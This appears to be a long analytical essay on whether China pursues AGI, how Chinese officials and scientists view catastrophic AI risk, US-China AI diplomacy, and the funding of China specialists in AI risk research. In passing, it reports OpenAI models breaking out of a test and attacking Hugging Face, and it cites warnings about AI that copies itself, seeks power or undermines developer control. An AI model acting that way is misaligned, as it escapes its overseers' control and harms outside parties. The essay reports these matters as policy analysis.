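However, almost any evidence would fit that reading. A delivery robot in Wuhan would count as a step towards AGI whether or not anybody intended it as one. A fairer test of the Wuhan theory is whether records from thousands of factories and hospitals are used to train a few general models. Qian reports that Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with each other, and that large platforms such as WeChat block other companies' data-collecting software. So widespread adoption has not yet produced a national pool of data for AI to learn from.

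The government's own motives for funding robots are probably more ordinary, since China has a low birth rate and expects its workforce to shrink. Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked institute for AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone matters more for China than the "grand narrative" of AGI.

Even so, the scientists have some influence. Laboratories justify AGI research by connecting it to AI Plus, and several items in the Five-Year Plan resemble phrases that scientists had used earlier. For example, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed in 2024 that fusing general and specialised models could lead to AGI, and the planners later called for developing both kinds side by side. They may have got the idea from him or from the many others who were saying similar things. A clearer channel was the Politburo's study session in April 2025, where Xi called for mobilisation. Zheng Nanning,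 a professor who thinks AGI must be able to cope with its surroundings, including people, as well as process data, briefed the leaders there. Qian describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not "AGI-pilled".

### How each country may misread the other

An American analyst searching Chinese documents for "recursive self-improvement" would have missed both the Shanghai Innovation Institute's work and MiniMax's. The institute presented its research as a contribution to AI Plus, and MiniMax said only that it was near "infinite agent scaling". Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automating code is useful whatever one believes about AGI, and Chinese researchers gain nothing by using Silicon Valley's terms for it. She advises analysts to track what laboratories can do and give less weight to the words their governments use.

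The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. An American who hears a Chinese scientist say "AGI" may picture superintelligent software that could disable an enemy's weapons, when the scientist means a robot that could learn any factory job.

Chinese observers can misread American motives too. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has contrasted China's practical use of AI with an American pursuit of AGI meant to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. There is some truth in this. Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina, told Transformer that AGI is "a heroic narrative" in the United States, of a kind he rarely sees in China, and Jordan Schneider thinks the people building American AI are still influenced by the science fiction they read when young. But American companies also want AGI because they expect to sell its work. A Chinese planner who relied on Ren's description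 could underestimate both how much American companies will spend and how soon the results might matter to Chinese industry.

Qian's account needs some revision after the events of late 2026. She inferred that if Beijing decided to race, it would not rush to build the purely software-based AGI that American laboratories have in mind. Yet Liang, whose commitment to AGI is the best documented in China, puts robots on the last step of the staircase and considers world models irrelevant to raising intelligence. He plans to reach AGI through AI that speeds up AI research, which is close to the American approach. Zhipu is now funding a self-training system. According to the five-stage road map, self-improvement had a relatively clear way forward in software engineering but faced much steeper obstacles in robotics. Qian had noted that DeepSeek showed no clear interest in robots and that Chinese developers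 disagreed about the best path. Since then, opinion among them seems to have shifted toward the American approach.

### How the specialists' view weakened during 2026

At the end of 2025, the usual view was that China was focusing on AI applications and leaving AGI to the Americans. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said on a podcast that December, "Thank god right now the PRC … doesn't strike me as being that AGI-pilled." He worried about what might happen if that changed. Most China specialists who wrote on the subject shared his view of China at the time, but considered DeepSeek an exception.

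The Five-Year Plan in March made that view slightly harder to hold, because the government had now named AGI as something to explore. Chan and Transformer still defended it in the spring. In June, the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap on self-improvement. Liang's remarks leaked in July, and the five-stage road map and Zhipu's new funding followed in September. Thompson wrote that month that experts' certainty was "weakening", citing the leak and a growing number of Chinese papers on self-improvement.

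Nearly all of this new evidence concerns companies and researchers. The specialists had claimed that the state was not leading a drive for AGI and that most of the industry was not interested in it. The claim about the industry has become hard to defend, at least for the leading developers. The claim about the state has weakened much less, because the only important new evidence against it is one cautious sentence in a long plan.

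The majority view has not reversed either. Chorzempa still described himself as an outlier in September, and according to Qian, many AI governance researchers in China believed that only DeepSeek, and perhaps Zhipu, were really pursuing AGI. Some of what changed was how foreign observers saw DeepSeek. It had been aiming at AGI well before its founder's words leaked, but those who had treated it as a curiosity began to see it as a sign of where the industry was going.

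### Signs of a state-led drive

The signs that would separate a national AGI project from a few ambitious companies are fairly easy to describe.

| Sign | What would count | What outsiders could see in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled compute | The state takes chips from several companies for one project | Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest AI chips, fewer than larger companies got |
| Secrecy | Rival laboratories stop publishing their models and methods at about the same time | Liang expected DeepSeek's best models to stay open |
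| Military direction | A military body sets the research goals of leading laboratories | The armed forces wanted to use AI, but no public evidence showed them directing these laboratories |
| Budget | Central funding for AGI comparable to the funding for chips | Liang was the largest backer of DeepSeek's first round, not the state chip fund that many had expected to lead it |

Each sign can mislead. The government's plan to coordinate where data centres go, set out in the Five-Year Plan, could look like the start of pooling. But DigiChina's *Forum* on technology in the plan explains it as an attempt to stop waste, because local officials had been building data centres to meet targets without checking whether anybody needed them. To tell the difference, an analyst would have to know who gets to use the chips. A single company might also stop releasing its models just to make more money, so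 secrecy would be much stronger evidence if competitors with different business plans all adopted it at the same time.

Military direction of AI research is the hardest sign to see from outside. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence, and they could buy a company's models without directing its research. If they began directing a laboratory, the contracts would probably be secret, so the lack of public evidence should count for less here than it does for budgets or chips.

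China's chip programme gives some idea of how visible an AGI project might be. Chan calls it "Manhattan Project-like", and by the table's standards the description fits. Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers, the state supports companies in almost every part of the supply chain, and the leadership has openly demanded extraordinary measures. Outsiders can follow much of this through sales figures, company announcements and press reports, and an AGI project of similar size would probably leave similar traces. But the comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because advanced chips are what a later AGI project would need most. If Beijing did plan one, it might well start by building up its chip industry as it is doing now.

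A country could also reach AGI without a state project. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, and people don't conclude from this that the United States isn't trying to build AGI. DeepSeek and Zhipu could likewise pursue AGI with private money while all four signs remained absent.

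## What Chinese officials and scientists say about catastrophic AI risk

People at a company can want to build AGI and still fear it, as some at American companies do. Anyone who hopes to slow AI development by agreement needs to know how much people in China share that fear. They might fear losing control of AI, or criminals using it to start an epidemic or shut down a power grid. Two accounts from 2023 gave foreigners nearly opposite answers.

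### Two accounts from 2023

The pessimistic assessment came from Lao Mein, a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI. Lao Mein wrote *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023) from inside China, for readers who were encouraged by a Chinese "AI guideline", apparently the CAC's draft measures of that April. Some of them thought it meant Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI. Lao Mein dismissed the guideline as public relations and argued that a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without being willing to give up nuclear weapons.

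The post drew on Lao Mein's personal experience. Lao Mein looked through China's forums on AI safety and effective altruism and found mostly expatriates and people living abroad, who wrote in English and repeated Western ideas. Only one group was doing technical research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and its founder was funding it himself. When Lao Mein described the danger to coworkers, they didn't deny it. They said it sounded interesting and that they might change jobs if a company paid well for such work, then went back to what they were doing.

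Lao Mein named one significant safety organisation, Anyuan, and said it was only trying to build up the field. Anyuan is the Chinese name of Concordia AI, a Beijing group that published the optimistic account, "State of AI Safety in China", that October. Its staff counted technical papers and the research groups that produced them, and surveyed government policy, companies' practices and experts' statements. They found safety research at well-known Chinese universities and laboratories.

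Readers could check Concordia's evidence but not Lao Mein's. One commenter complained that Lao Mein's post offered "~0 evidence" and gave links to Chinese newspapers as an example of what was missing. Another, who had left China in 2015, said that a Chinese magazine's interview with them about AI safety had been viewed more than 100,000 times on WeChat and had drawn only positive comments. However, Concordia exists to promote AI safety in China, so it had a reason to conclude that the field there was worth supporting.

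Both accounts could seem right because they measured different things. Lao Mein was looking for a community of people who believe that AI might end humanity and who organise their lives around preventing it. Concordia counted safety research, including methods for stopping chatbots from explaining how to build a bomb, whatever the researchers thought about extinction. Lao Mein's coworkers would never have posted on an effective altruism forum, but they said they would have taken a well-paid job in a safety laboratory.

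Lao Mein was right that the draft measures did not signal interest in a treaty. But companies and legal experts in China were discussing the draft in public, contrary to the post's claim that nobody was, and within four months it had become a binding rule. Lao Mein also predicted that, on its present course, China would still have no safety field in five years. That forecast has done badly, since Concordia's 2025 edition found that the number of Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI had more than doubled in a year. AI research of every kind was growing, though, so the increase doesn't show that Chinese researchers had become twice as worried.

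### Scientists who warn of catastrophe

A few senior Chinese scientists state their own views plainly. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and has long worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026 that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) used another of his remarks as a headline, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) ("The risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed").

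Zeng had given his reasons that January in a conversation with a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. He thought present methods might handle near-term problems such as leaks of private data and false information, but he expected the usual technique of training a model on human feedback to fail for superintelligence. He would prefer a system that developed moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, though he did not explain how anyone would build one. He also wanted an international body with real power to coordinate AI governance.

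In October 2023, Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, joined Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the United States in starting the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by Zhang's institute, 清华大学智能产业研究院, reports that participants signed a statement warning that groups with little technical skill might be able within a year to carry out some cyberattacks that now require a state. They also called on countries to work together against the misuse of AI in biology.

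Misuse by third parties may be the easiest danger for China and the United States to discuss, because neither has to accept limits on its own progress first. In February 2026 researchers from another Tsinghua centre discussed it in Munich with Brookings and a mediation group, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. The Tsinghua centre's report the next month covered terrorists' use of capable language models and whether the two countries could jointly contain the danger.

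These people are distinguished, and some of them advise the government, but their statements do not bind anyone else. Gao Wen's record also shows why scientists should not be sorted into two camps. In 2021 he co-wrote a Chinese paper on technical responses to the dangers of strong AI, including the danger that people could not control a system with a will of its own. He later told the Hong Kong forum that development was paramount.

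### An association to speak for China

In February 2025 some of the same people launched the China AI Safety and Development Association alongside an international AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is a study of the association based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

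They found that the Chinese association's main job was to represent China in discussions abroad. It did not appear to have been set up to test anything, whereas the British and American institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The association was a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research institutes under the industry ministry, and its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Forming a coalition spared the government from choosing one body to lead on AI safety.

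It is unclear how official the association is. Its leaders, who included Andrew Yao, the State Council adviser Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, credibly claimed government support. Singer and colleagues thought these experts were genuinely worried about catastrophe, but the government probably backed them mostly to get a place in international discussions. One surprising member was a centre under the industry ministry that has little to do with AI and does some work for the arms industry. Singer and colleagues suggested it might be there to provide administrative support, or to argue for development against the members who care most about safety.

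The history they traced helps explain why the two accounts of 2023 disagreed. In the late 2010s, only a small group of Chinese scientists were concerned about catastrophe. In 2023, after Lao Mein's post, prominent Chinese figures signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and others attended the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Singer and colleagues think these events made the subject respectable in Chinese policy circles, although it still ranked below economic growth.

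In June 2025 they proposed that an early test of the association's influence at home would be whether top leaders took up the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, and whether concrete commitments followed. Xi gave the opening speech at the following year's conference and called for measures against loss of control. But the specific promises that a commentator for *Qiushi*'s website picked out were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, which are useful aid but don't address loss of control.

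### The emergency plan and the Governance Framework

In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new national emergency plan that lists AI *anquan* (safety or security) among its risks, alongside disasters such as floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. It is the most authoritative Chinese document on AI emergencies, and officials have to take it seriously because it comes from the top of both the Party and the government. But it is also one of the least specific, since *anquan* could mean a wave of deepfakes as easily as a system that nobody can shut down. And because it is a plan for responding to emergencies, it doesn't require developers to do anything to prevent them.

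Two months later, at the Politburo study session where he called for self-reliance in AI, Xi also asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This wording seems to have become a set phrase, since a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website repeated it almost exactly in July 2026. Under the rules for reading Party language, Xi's use of the phrase in a speech to the Politburo matters more than its repetition.

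The AI Safety Governance Framework is more specific and much less authoritative. The first version, published by China's cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024, already warned that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026.

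The framework shows that technical experts working under the internet regulator have considered the same scenarios that worry American researchers, and have been willing to publish them as official guidance since 2024. But it imposes no penalties, and in 2025 the standard that companies have to meet in practice lost its advice to watch for AI that copies itself. Citing the framework as Chinese regulation therefore gives it too much weight, though a later regulation could build on it.

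### An "intelligence explosion" in the Party's journal

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers, jacquesthibs adds, may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article did not call for AI development to slow down.

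The translation is open to dispute as well. The journal's term was 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers understand more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The usual Chinese term for AI rapidly improving itself is 智能爆炸, which uses the ordinary word for an explosion. A writer who only wanted to say that AI was advancing very fast could have chosen 爆发. However, the choice of word makes little difference to the warning, because the article went on to describe a possible threat to human survival, which is hard to read as a figure of speech.

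How much weight it deserves depends partly on what else the Party's publications printed that year, and they printed almost every view. In May, Yu Xiaohui, who heads a research academy under the industry ministry, described AI in *Qiushi* as a field of competition between countries and cited Xi's description of its development as a strategic question. Yu's academy belongs to the safety association. In June, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal, invited three scholars to discuss AI. One of them, Yang Jianlei, wrote that the panic about machines replacing people came from ignorance of the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or will.

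Three more commentaries appeared in July. The first, published in *Qiushi* itself under the pen name Wen Ping, had a title that translates as "Let technology always be a tool for people". Four days later the website's commentator explained Xi's remark that AI, like a fine horse, should run both fast and steadily. The commentator wrote that "steadiness without speed is stagnation" and that speed without steadiness is recklessness. The commentator listed biased algorithms, narrow news feeds and misused data as dangers, none of which is a catastrophic risk.

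The third appeared on the website on 24 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The writer, Zhong Yan, compared OpenAI's models to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that ruins the Earth by making paperclips, quoted one leading researcher's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and reported that more and more people considered the risk real. Zhong blamed the United States for leaving AI to the market, criticised Europe for regulating it too strictly, and wrote that the answer was by no means to stop developing AI.

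The Party press had therefore taken loss of control seriously before the November article, and Zhong had already reported Elon Musk's view that AI might threaten human survival. In November, the journal gave that warning itself. Sheehan's judgement is compatible with the sceptical reading, since the strongest statement so far can still fall well short of a decision. It would be a better sign of a change in policy if the phrase appeared in a Central Committee document, or if a ministry cited it when drafting a rule.

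In an essay that newspapers presented as a warning from Beijing, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that adversaries' use of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security." He was also worried about AI's growing ability to find and exploit flaws in software. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* notes that he did not mention the American calls to slow down, which appeared the same weekend. Chen writes mostly about the danger from enemies who control AI, and much less about AI that nobody controls. A minister with that concern may well conclude that China needs to develop its own AI faster.

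### Experts who reject a slowdown

The clearest Chinese answers to those American calls came at the Hong Kong forum that newspapers reported in early December 2026. Gao Wen said that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who had doubted the "grand narrative" of AGI in Qian's earlier report, thought that evidence and the market should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He presumably meant the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He sees AI as something engineers build, and he thinks civil aviation shows that strict safety rules and innovation can go together.

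Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wanted the law to require developers to report incidents. The panel agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, according to Free Press Journal, which relayed a *South China Morning Post* report. Amodei had just proposed a legal speed limit on such self-improvement. Gao's idea overlaps with that proposal, since a system that builds its own successor may well change its goals, but he was willing to restrict only particular systems, not progress in general.

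Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If they don't, a restriction like Gao's, which applies only to systems known to be dangerous, could come too late. People who want to slow the whole field make much the same argument, though Xue did not conclude that the field should slow down.

Distrust of American motives is another reason to refuse. The *Global Times* article that quoted Speaker Johnson presented both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China. Lao Mein anticipated this in 2023 by imagining a scientist who tells a friend in the Politburo that some Americans want a treaty limiting AI, while their country does its best to cripple China's AI industry. Chen's essay expresses a similar suspicion that countries ahead in AI will use national security as an excuse to control technology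 and monopolise standards.

That suspicion is harder to dismiss because the United States restricts chip sales to China and Amodei tied the permissible length of a slowdown to America's lead. A Chinese official who took the American proposals literally would conclude that they keep China behind, and could reject them while still fearing a loss of control of AI. So the refusals are good evidence that prominent Chinese experts oppose a slowdown on the terms the American executives have proposed, but weaker evidence that they would oppose an agreement that treated both countries equally.

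### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026, in Washington in September and at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. The dialogue's next session was due in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

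| Announced | What was agreed | What outsiders knew by early December |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI risks | The officials expected to lead it apparently held no follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen |
| September | Notification of AI incidents | Status unclear |
| November | Humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI | No written statement included it |
| November | "Joint guardrails" | China's short record of the meeting added little detail |

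American officials' new vocabulary makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are. The Trump administration has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its official language, so an American official who mentions a dialogue on super intelligence may only mean AI. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry as telling reporters who asked about the term that it "respects the U.S. formulation". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports the same answer. The ministry was being polite about a name, so its answer is not evidence of Chinese concern about superintelligence.

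The evidence for the military agreement is an interview that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave to CNBC. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, as saying that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies can. Keeping a human involved would slow those decisions, so the promise would constrain the armed forces if they kept it. But outsiders could hardly tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. In 2024 Xi and President Biden made a narrower commitment, to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that one in writing.

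On 19 November Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", and said the United States would allow nothing that stifled the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But the next day he announced the joint guardrails. With this record, it would be as hard for a Chinese analyst to judge whether American concern about AI is sincere as it is for Americans to judge China's.

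Gong told the Hong Kong forum that the incident mechanism still needed the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Until they do, each side can decide that an embarrassing failure doesn't qualify.

### How to test whether the concern is sincere

One test of a statement is what the person or government risks or gives up by making it. Beijing has given up little for most of its official statements. The association required no new agency and put no duties on developers, and a mention in an emergency plan doesn't delay any company's product. By contrast, Beijing kept its political controls on chatbots even when they were expensive for companies, which shows what it does when a danger really worries it. It is harder to judge what the scientists risk. Lao Mein thought that China punishes odd ideas more harshly than America does, which would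 make Zeng's warnings brave. But Zeng also runs an institute devoted to AI safety, so talking about extinction is now part of his job.

Statements that require no sacrifice don't prove indifference either. Chinese developers are about half a year behind American ones, and some may reasonably expect the worst failures to happen in American laboratories first. Amodei and Altman both say their companies slowed internal development in 2026, and Altman says this hurt OpenAI competitively. If DeepSeek or Alibaba held back a finished model for similar reasons, that would be much better evidence of concern than another signed statement.

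Comparing Chinese texts with their English versions is another check, because a government or scientist trying to impress foreigners might say less at home. Zeng's conversation with the *People's Daily* (人民日报), the Party's own newspaper, contains the same advice in both languages, and only the headline is bolder in English. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), has the subtitle "Better slow than sorry" and a note that the views aren't necessarily the newspaper's. The Chinese headline, as shown on the newspaper's website, is only a question about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. But in the Chinese text, 人民日报 (2026), Zeng also says it is better to slow down slightly and make safety solid than to chase quick results and lead humanity into a danger it can't recover from.

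The association is presented differently in English and Chinese. Its English name puts safety before development, and its founders described it in an English-language article as China's version of an AI safety institute. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development first, and "research network" sounds less official than "association". The word order is a small difference, and "development and security" is a stock pairing in Party language, but it does support Singer and colleagues' view that the association was mainly for foreign audiences.

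The actions of companies and regulators are the best test of these statements, and the hardest to apply from outside. Three of the association's members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, already test models for safety, although Singer and colleagues could not always tell what the tests covered or how good they were. Some tests check for content that harms China's image, and others for help with making dangerous chemicals. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, with "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory's researchers then tested recent Chinese and foreign models and reported that none had crossed one. This is real work on catastrophic risk by a state-backed institution, but no regulator has required other developers to do the same.

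Chinese regulators could act without an agreement with the United States. They could require developers to test for the dangers described in the Governance Framework before releasing a model, or extend their filing rules to models that companies use only internally. Either step would slow Chinese companies down, and foreigners could read the rule. The incident mechanism would be a harder test, because it would require Beijing to share bad news. If a Chinese company's agents ever attack an outside system, as OpenAI's did, officials will have to decide whether to tell Washington.

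## How China specialists came into AI risk research

People who feared an AI catastrophe noticed fairly early that they knew little about China. Todd and Tse (2018) wrote in *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* that few people in effective altruism knew much about the country. They were writing for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that helped start the movement, and proposed adding China specialists to its list of priority careers. Todd, a co-founder of the organisation, admitted that he had studied history at school for 13 years without a single module on China.

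The updated version of 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* called for only 10 to 20 people to develop real expertise within a few years. Good knowledge meant at least three years of studying the relevant subjects or living in China. About four of the first ten people would work on AI.

Candidates also had to understand effective altruism and have contacts in the movement, because its organisations would otherwise find their advice hard to use. This requirement made sense if the aim was to get advice acted on quickly, but it favoured recent graduates who already worried about extinction over senior scholars of the Communist Party who thought the worry far-fetched. Those scholars might have been quicker to notice mistaken assumptions about Beijing.

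Todd and Tse advised against trying to spread effective altruism in China and recommended making a few strong connections with Chinese experts instead, because first impressions are hard to undo. The Chinese government is wary of private groups that seek change from below, so one mistake could get an organisation permanently blacklisted. An early Chinese translation of "effective altruism" suggested great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology. One early translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differed by a single character from the title of a computer game, 生化危机. If others followed Todd and Tse's advice, it may partly explain why Lao Mein found hardly any Chinese grassroots movement in 2023, even though Chinese and foreign scientists were already meeting.

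A later career review, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, estimates that around 100 people were working full-time on cooperation between China and the West on AI safety and governance in 2021. The figure is based on two guesses, that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked on AI governance and that fewer than a tenth of them worked on this part of it. It doesn't show that the movement met its target, because the 100 need not have had any connection with effective altruism or three years' experience of China. The review covers Chinese institutions as of 2026 but still uses the 2021 estimate, so nobody seems to have a better one.

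### A complaint about whose values count

Alignment researchers ask how to make an AI system pursue human values. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and long-time effective altruist, has objected in many comments on the movement's online forum that people, companies and countries want incompatible things. He suspects that these conflicts make alignment impossible even in principle. He also objects that most effective altruists come from a few Western democracies whose politics are a poor guide to China's.

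He also worries that American optimism might convince Chinese leaders that Americans are about to solve alignment, in which case they may decide to wait and copy the solution. Martin Chorzempa lends this some support, since he thinks Chinese companies are content to let American ones deal with the hard safety problems first. Geoffrey Miller says he constantly sees the claim on social media that China would rush ahead if the United States slowed down, and he doubts it.

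He has read about China for over 20 years, has visited, and has taught online for a Chinese university, but he says he is no China expert. Some of his judgements need more support than he gives them. For example, he sees little expansionism in Chinese policy beyond Taiwan, but governments with rival claims in the South China Sea would disagree. His point about conflicting values doesn't depend on such judgements. The China specialists who came into AI risk research have done little to answer that point, because they have mostly studied regulation, companies and chips.

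### Oxford, Washington and Beijing

Several of these specialists came through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ding wrote his 2018 report there, and Tse was a policy affiliate. The two also compiled a syllabus on AI and China with two colleagues. The institute's director, Nick Bostrom, spoke at a 2017 AI congress in Tianjin that China's science ministry helped host. Jack Ma of Alibaba and Robin Li of Baidu spoke there too. By the time Oxford closed the institute in 2024, its former researchers had spread into think tanks and government.

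Far more money went to Washington. In January 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted $55 million over five years to start CSET at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and had earlier studied existential risk at the Oxford institute. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) describes eight of the founding staff, and only two of the biographies, those of William Hannas and Helen Toner, mention living in China or working from Chinese sources. Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of published material on Chinese science and technology, and had taught Chinese at Georgetown. Toner had worked for the foundation, then lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI.

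The foundation said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He moved to the White House in 2021, but that August the foundation still granted CSET another $38.9 million, on top of the $8 million it gave in January. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. The foundation's three grants total almost $102 million.

Schneider and Prasad's *War between the US and China* (2022) presents CSET as a model for other research on China, largely because of how the foundation funded it. A typical think tank report has a budget of $100,000 to $200,000, and Schneider guessed that some of CSET's cost more than $750,000. CSET's researchers could buy commercial data, spend years on one subject, and answer officials' questions without first finding a client to pay. By 2022 they had also translated over 100 Chinese policy documents, which anyone could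 use.

Schneider and Prasad estimate that the salaries of all researchers outside the US government who study contemporary China total about $70 million a year. Grants to CSET average roughly $15 million a year, though CSET also studies many other subjects. One donor with an interest in AI risk had therefore become one of the largest funders of American research on Chinese technology.

Tse went on to found Concordia AI in Beijing. Concordia publishes reports on the state of AI safety in China and an English newsletter, which had reached its 21st issue by mid-2025. At the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, Sheehan wrote studies of how China makes its AI rules. Carnegie is much older and broader than CSET, but it too has received money from Coefficient Giving, for work on Chinese views of biosecurity. The Oxford China Policy Lab, a newer group, has had help from the Berkeley Existential Risk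 Initiative, a charity that supports university research on existential risks.

ChinaTalk grew with very little philanthropic help. Schneider raised $37,567 on the donation site Manifund for its coverage of China and AI. That was about a twentieth of what he thought CSET's most expensive reports cost. He could pay guest writers only $100 each, so he couldn't ask them for much. He hoped to commission longer research, pay a scholar to design an online course on reading Party documents, and train young analysts.

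Chinese and foreign scientists also met directly, and the best known of these meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a 2025 dialogue in Shanghai, leading Chinese scientists and governance experts agreed that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control. Nobody at these meetings can commit a government, but foreign researchers learn which dangers their Chinese colleagues take seriously.

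Newcomers can now start from a shared reading list, Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues' *China x AI Reference list* (2025). Volunteers published the first version in February 2024, using the readings for a six-week discussion group. The list includes Aschenbrenner's essays and "AI 2027" alongside critics of the race claim. The compilers warn readers who don't know Chinese and have never lived in China not to form very strong views from these sources. They also recommend caution about any sentence beginning "China does".

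### Chip controls and doubts about the race

People from CSET influenced policy most clearly through the chip export controls of October 2022. Transformer, citing WIRED, credits key work on the controls to several people whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. Buchanan was a senior fellow at CSET, then directed technology policy at the National Security Council before becoming the White House special adviser on AI, according to his introduction in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Saif Khan, CSET's semiconductor expert, had joined the council in April 2021.

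Events as well as expertise led to the export controls. In August 2022 China held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a former official said that the controls were not a direct response, but that steps "well under way became all the more urgent". Also in August 2022, the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell two of its leading AI chips to China. Officials had a detailed plan ready when they wanted to act because of research prepared years earlier, but they might have acted without it.

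Most of the people named in these accounts were not China specialists. Buchanan was a cybersecurity scholar and Khan was a lawyer with a physics degree. To design the controls, officials mainly had to know which machines make advanced chips and which companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and the United States control their supply. Knowledge of China matters more for predicting how China will respond. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says the question is how long America and its allies can keep their advantage. That depends partly on how soon China learns to make the equipment itself, and Chinese budgets, company filings and trade journals are among the best public evidence on this.

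When the foundation behind CSET explained its 2019 grant, it said that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much worse. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The two positions are compatible if a large lead gives the United States time to slow down and make AI safe, as Amodei argues. But the grant, though intended partly to temper the pursuit of superiority, also funded the training of people who helped to pursue it.

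Other specialists have criticised the controls or the reasons for them. Paul Triolo, who helped translate China's 2017 AI plan, now advises companies on China for a consulting firm, so the restrictions may cost some of his clients money. He argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that controls that began by protecting a few critical technologies now cover large parts of the semiconductor and computing industries. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to the fear that China could misuse AI and would gain an unspecified advantage by reaching AGI first.

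Specialists with similar training have also done much to weaken the race claim. Transformer interviewed critics including Sheehan at Carnegie, Graham Webster at Stanford and Kwan Yee Ng at Concordia, who said that talk of a race "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". At CSET, Toner argued in 2023 that Americans overrated Chinese AI, while Hannas warned that they were overlooking unfamiliar Chinese routes to general AI.

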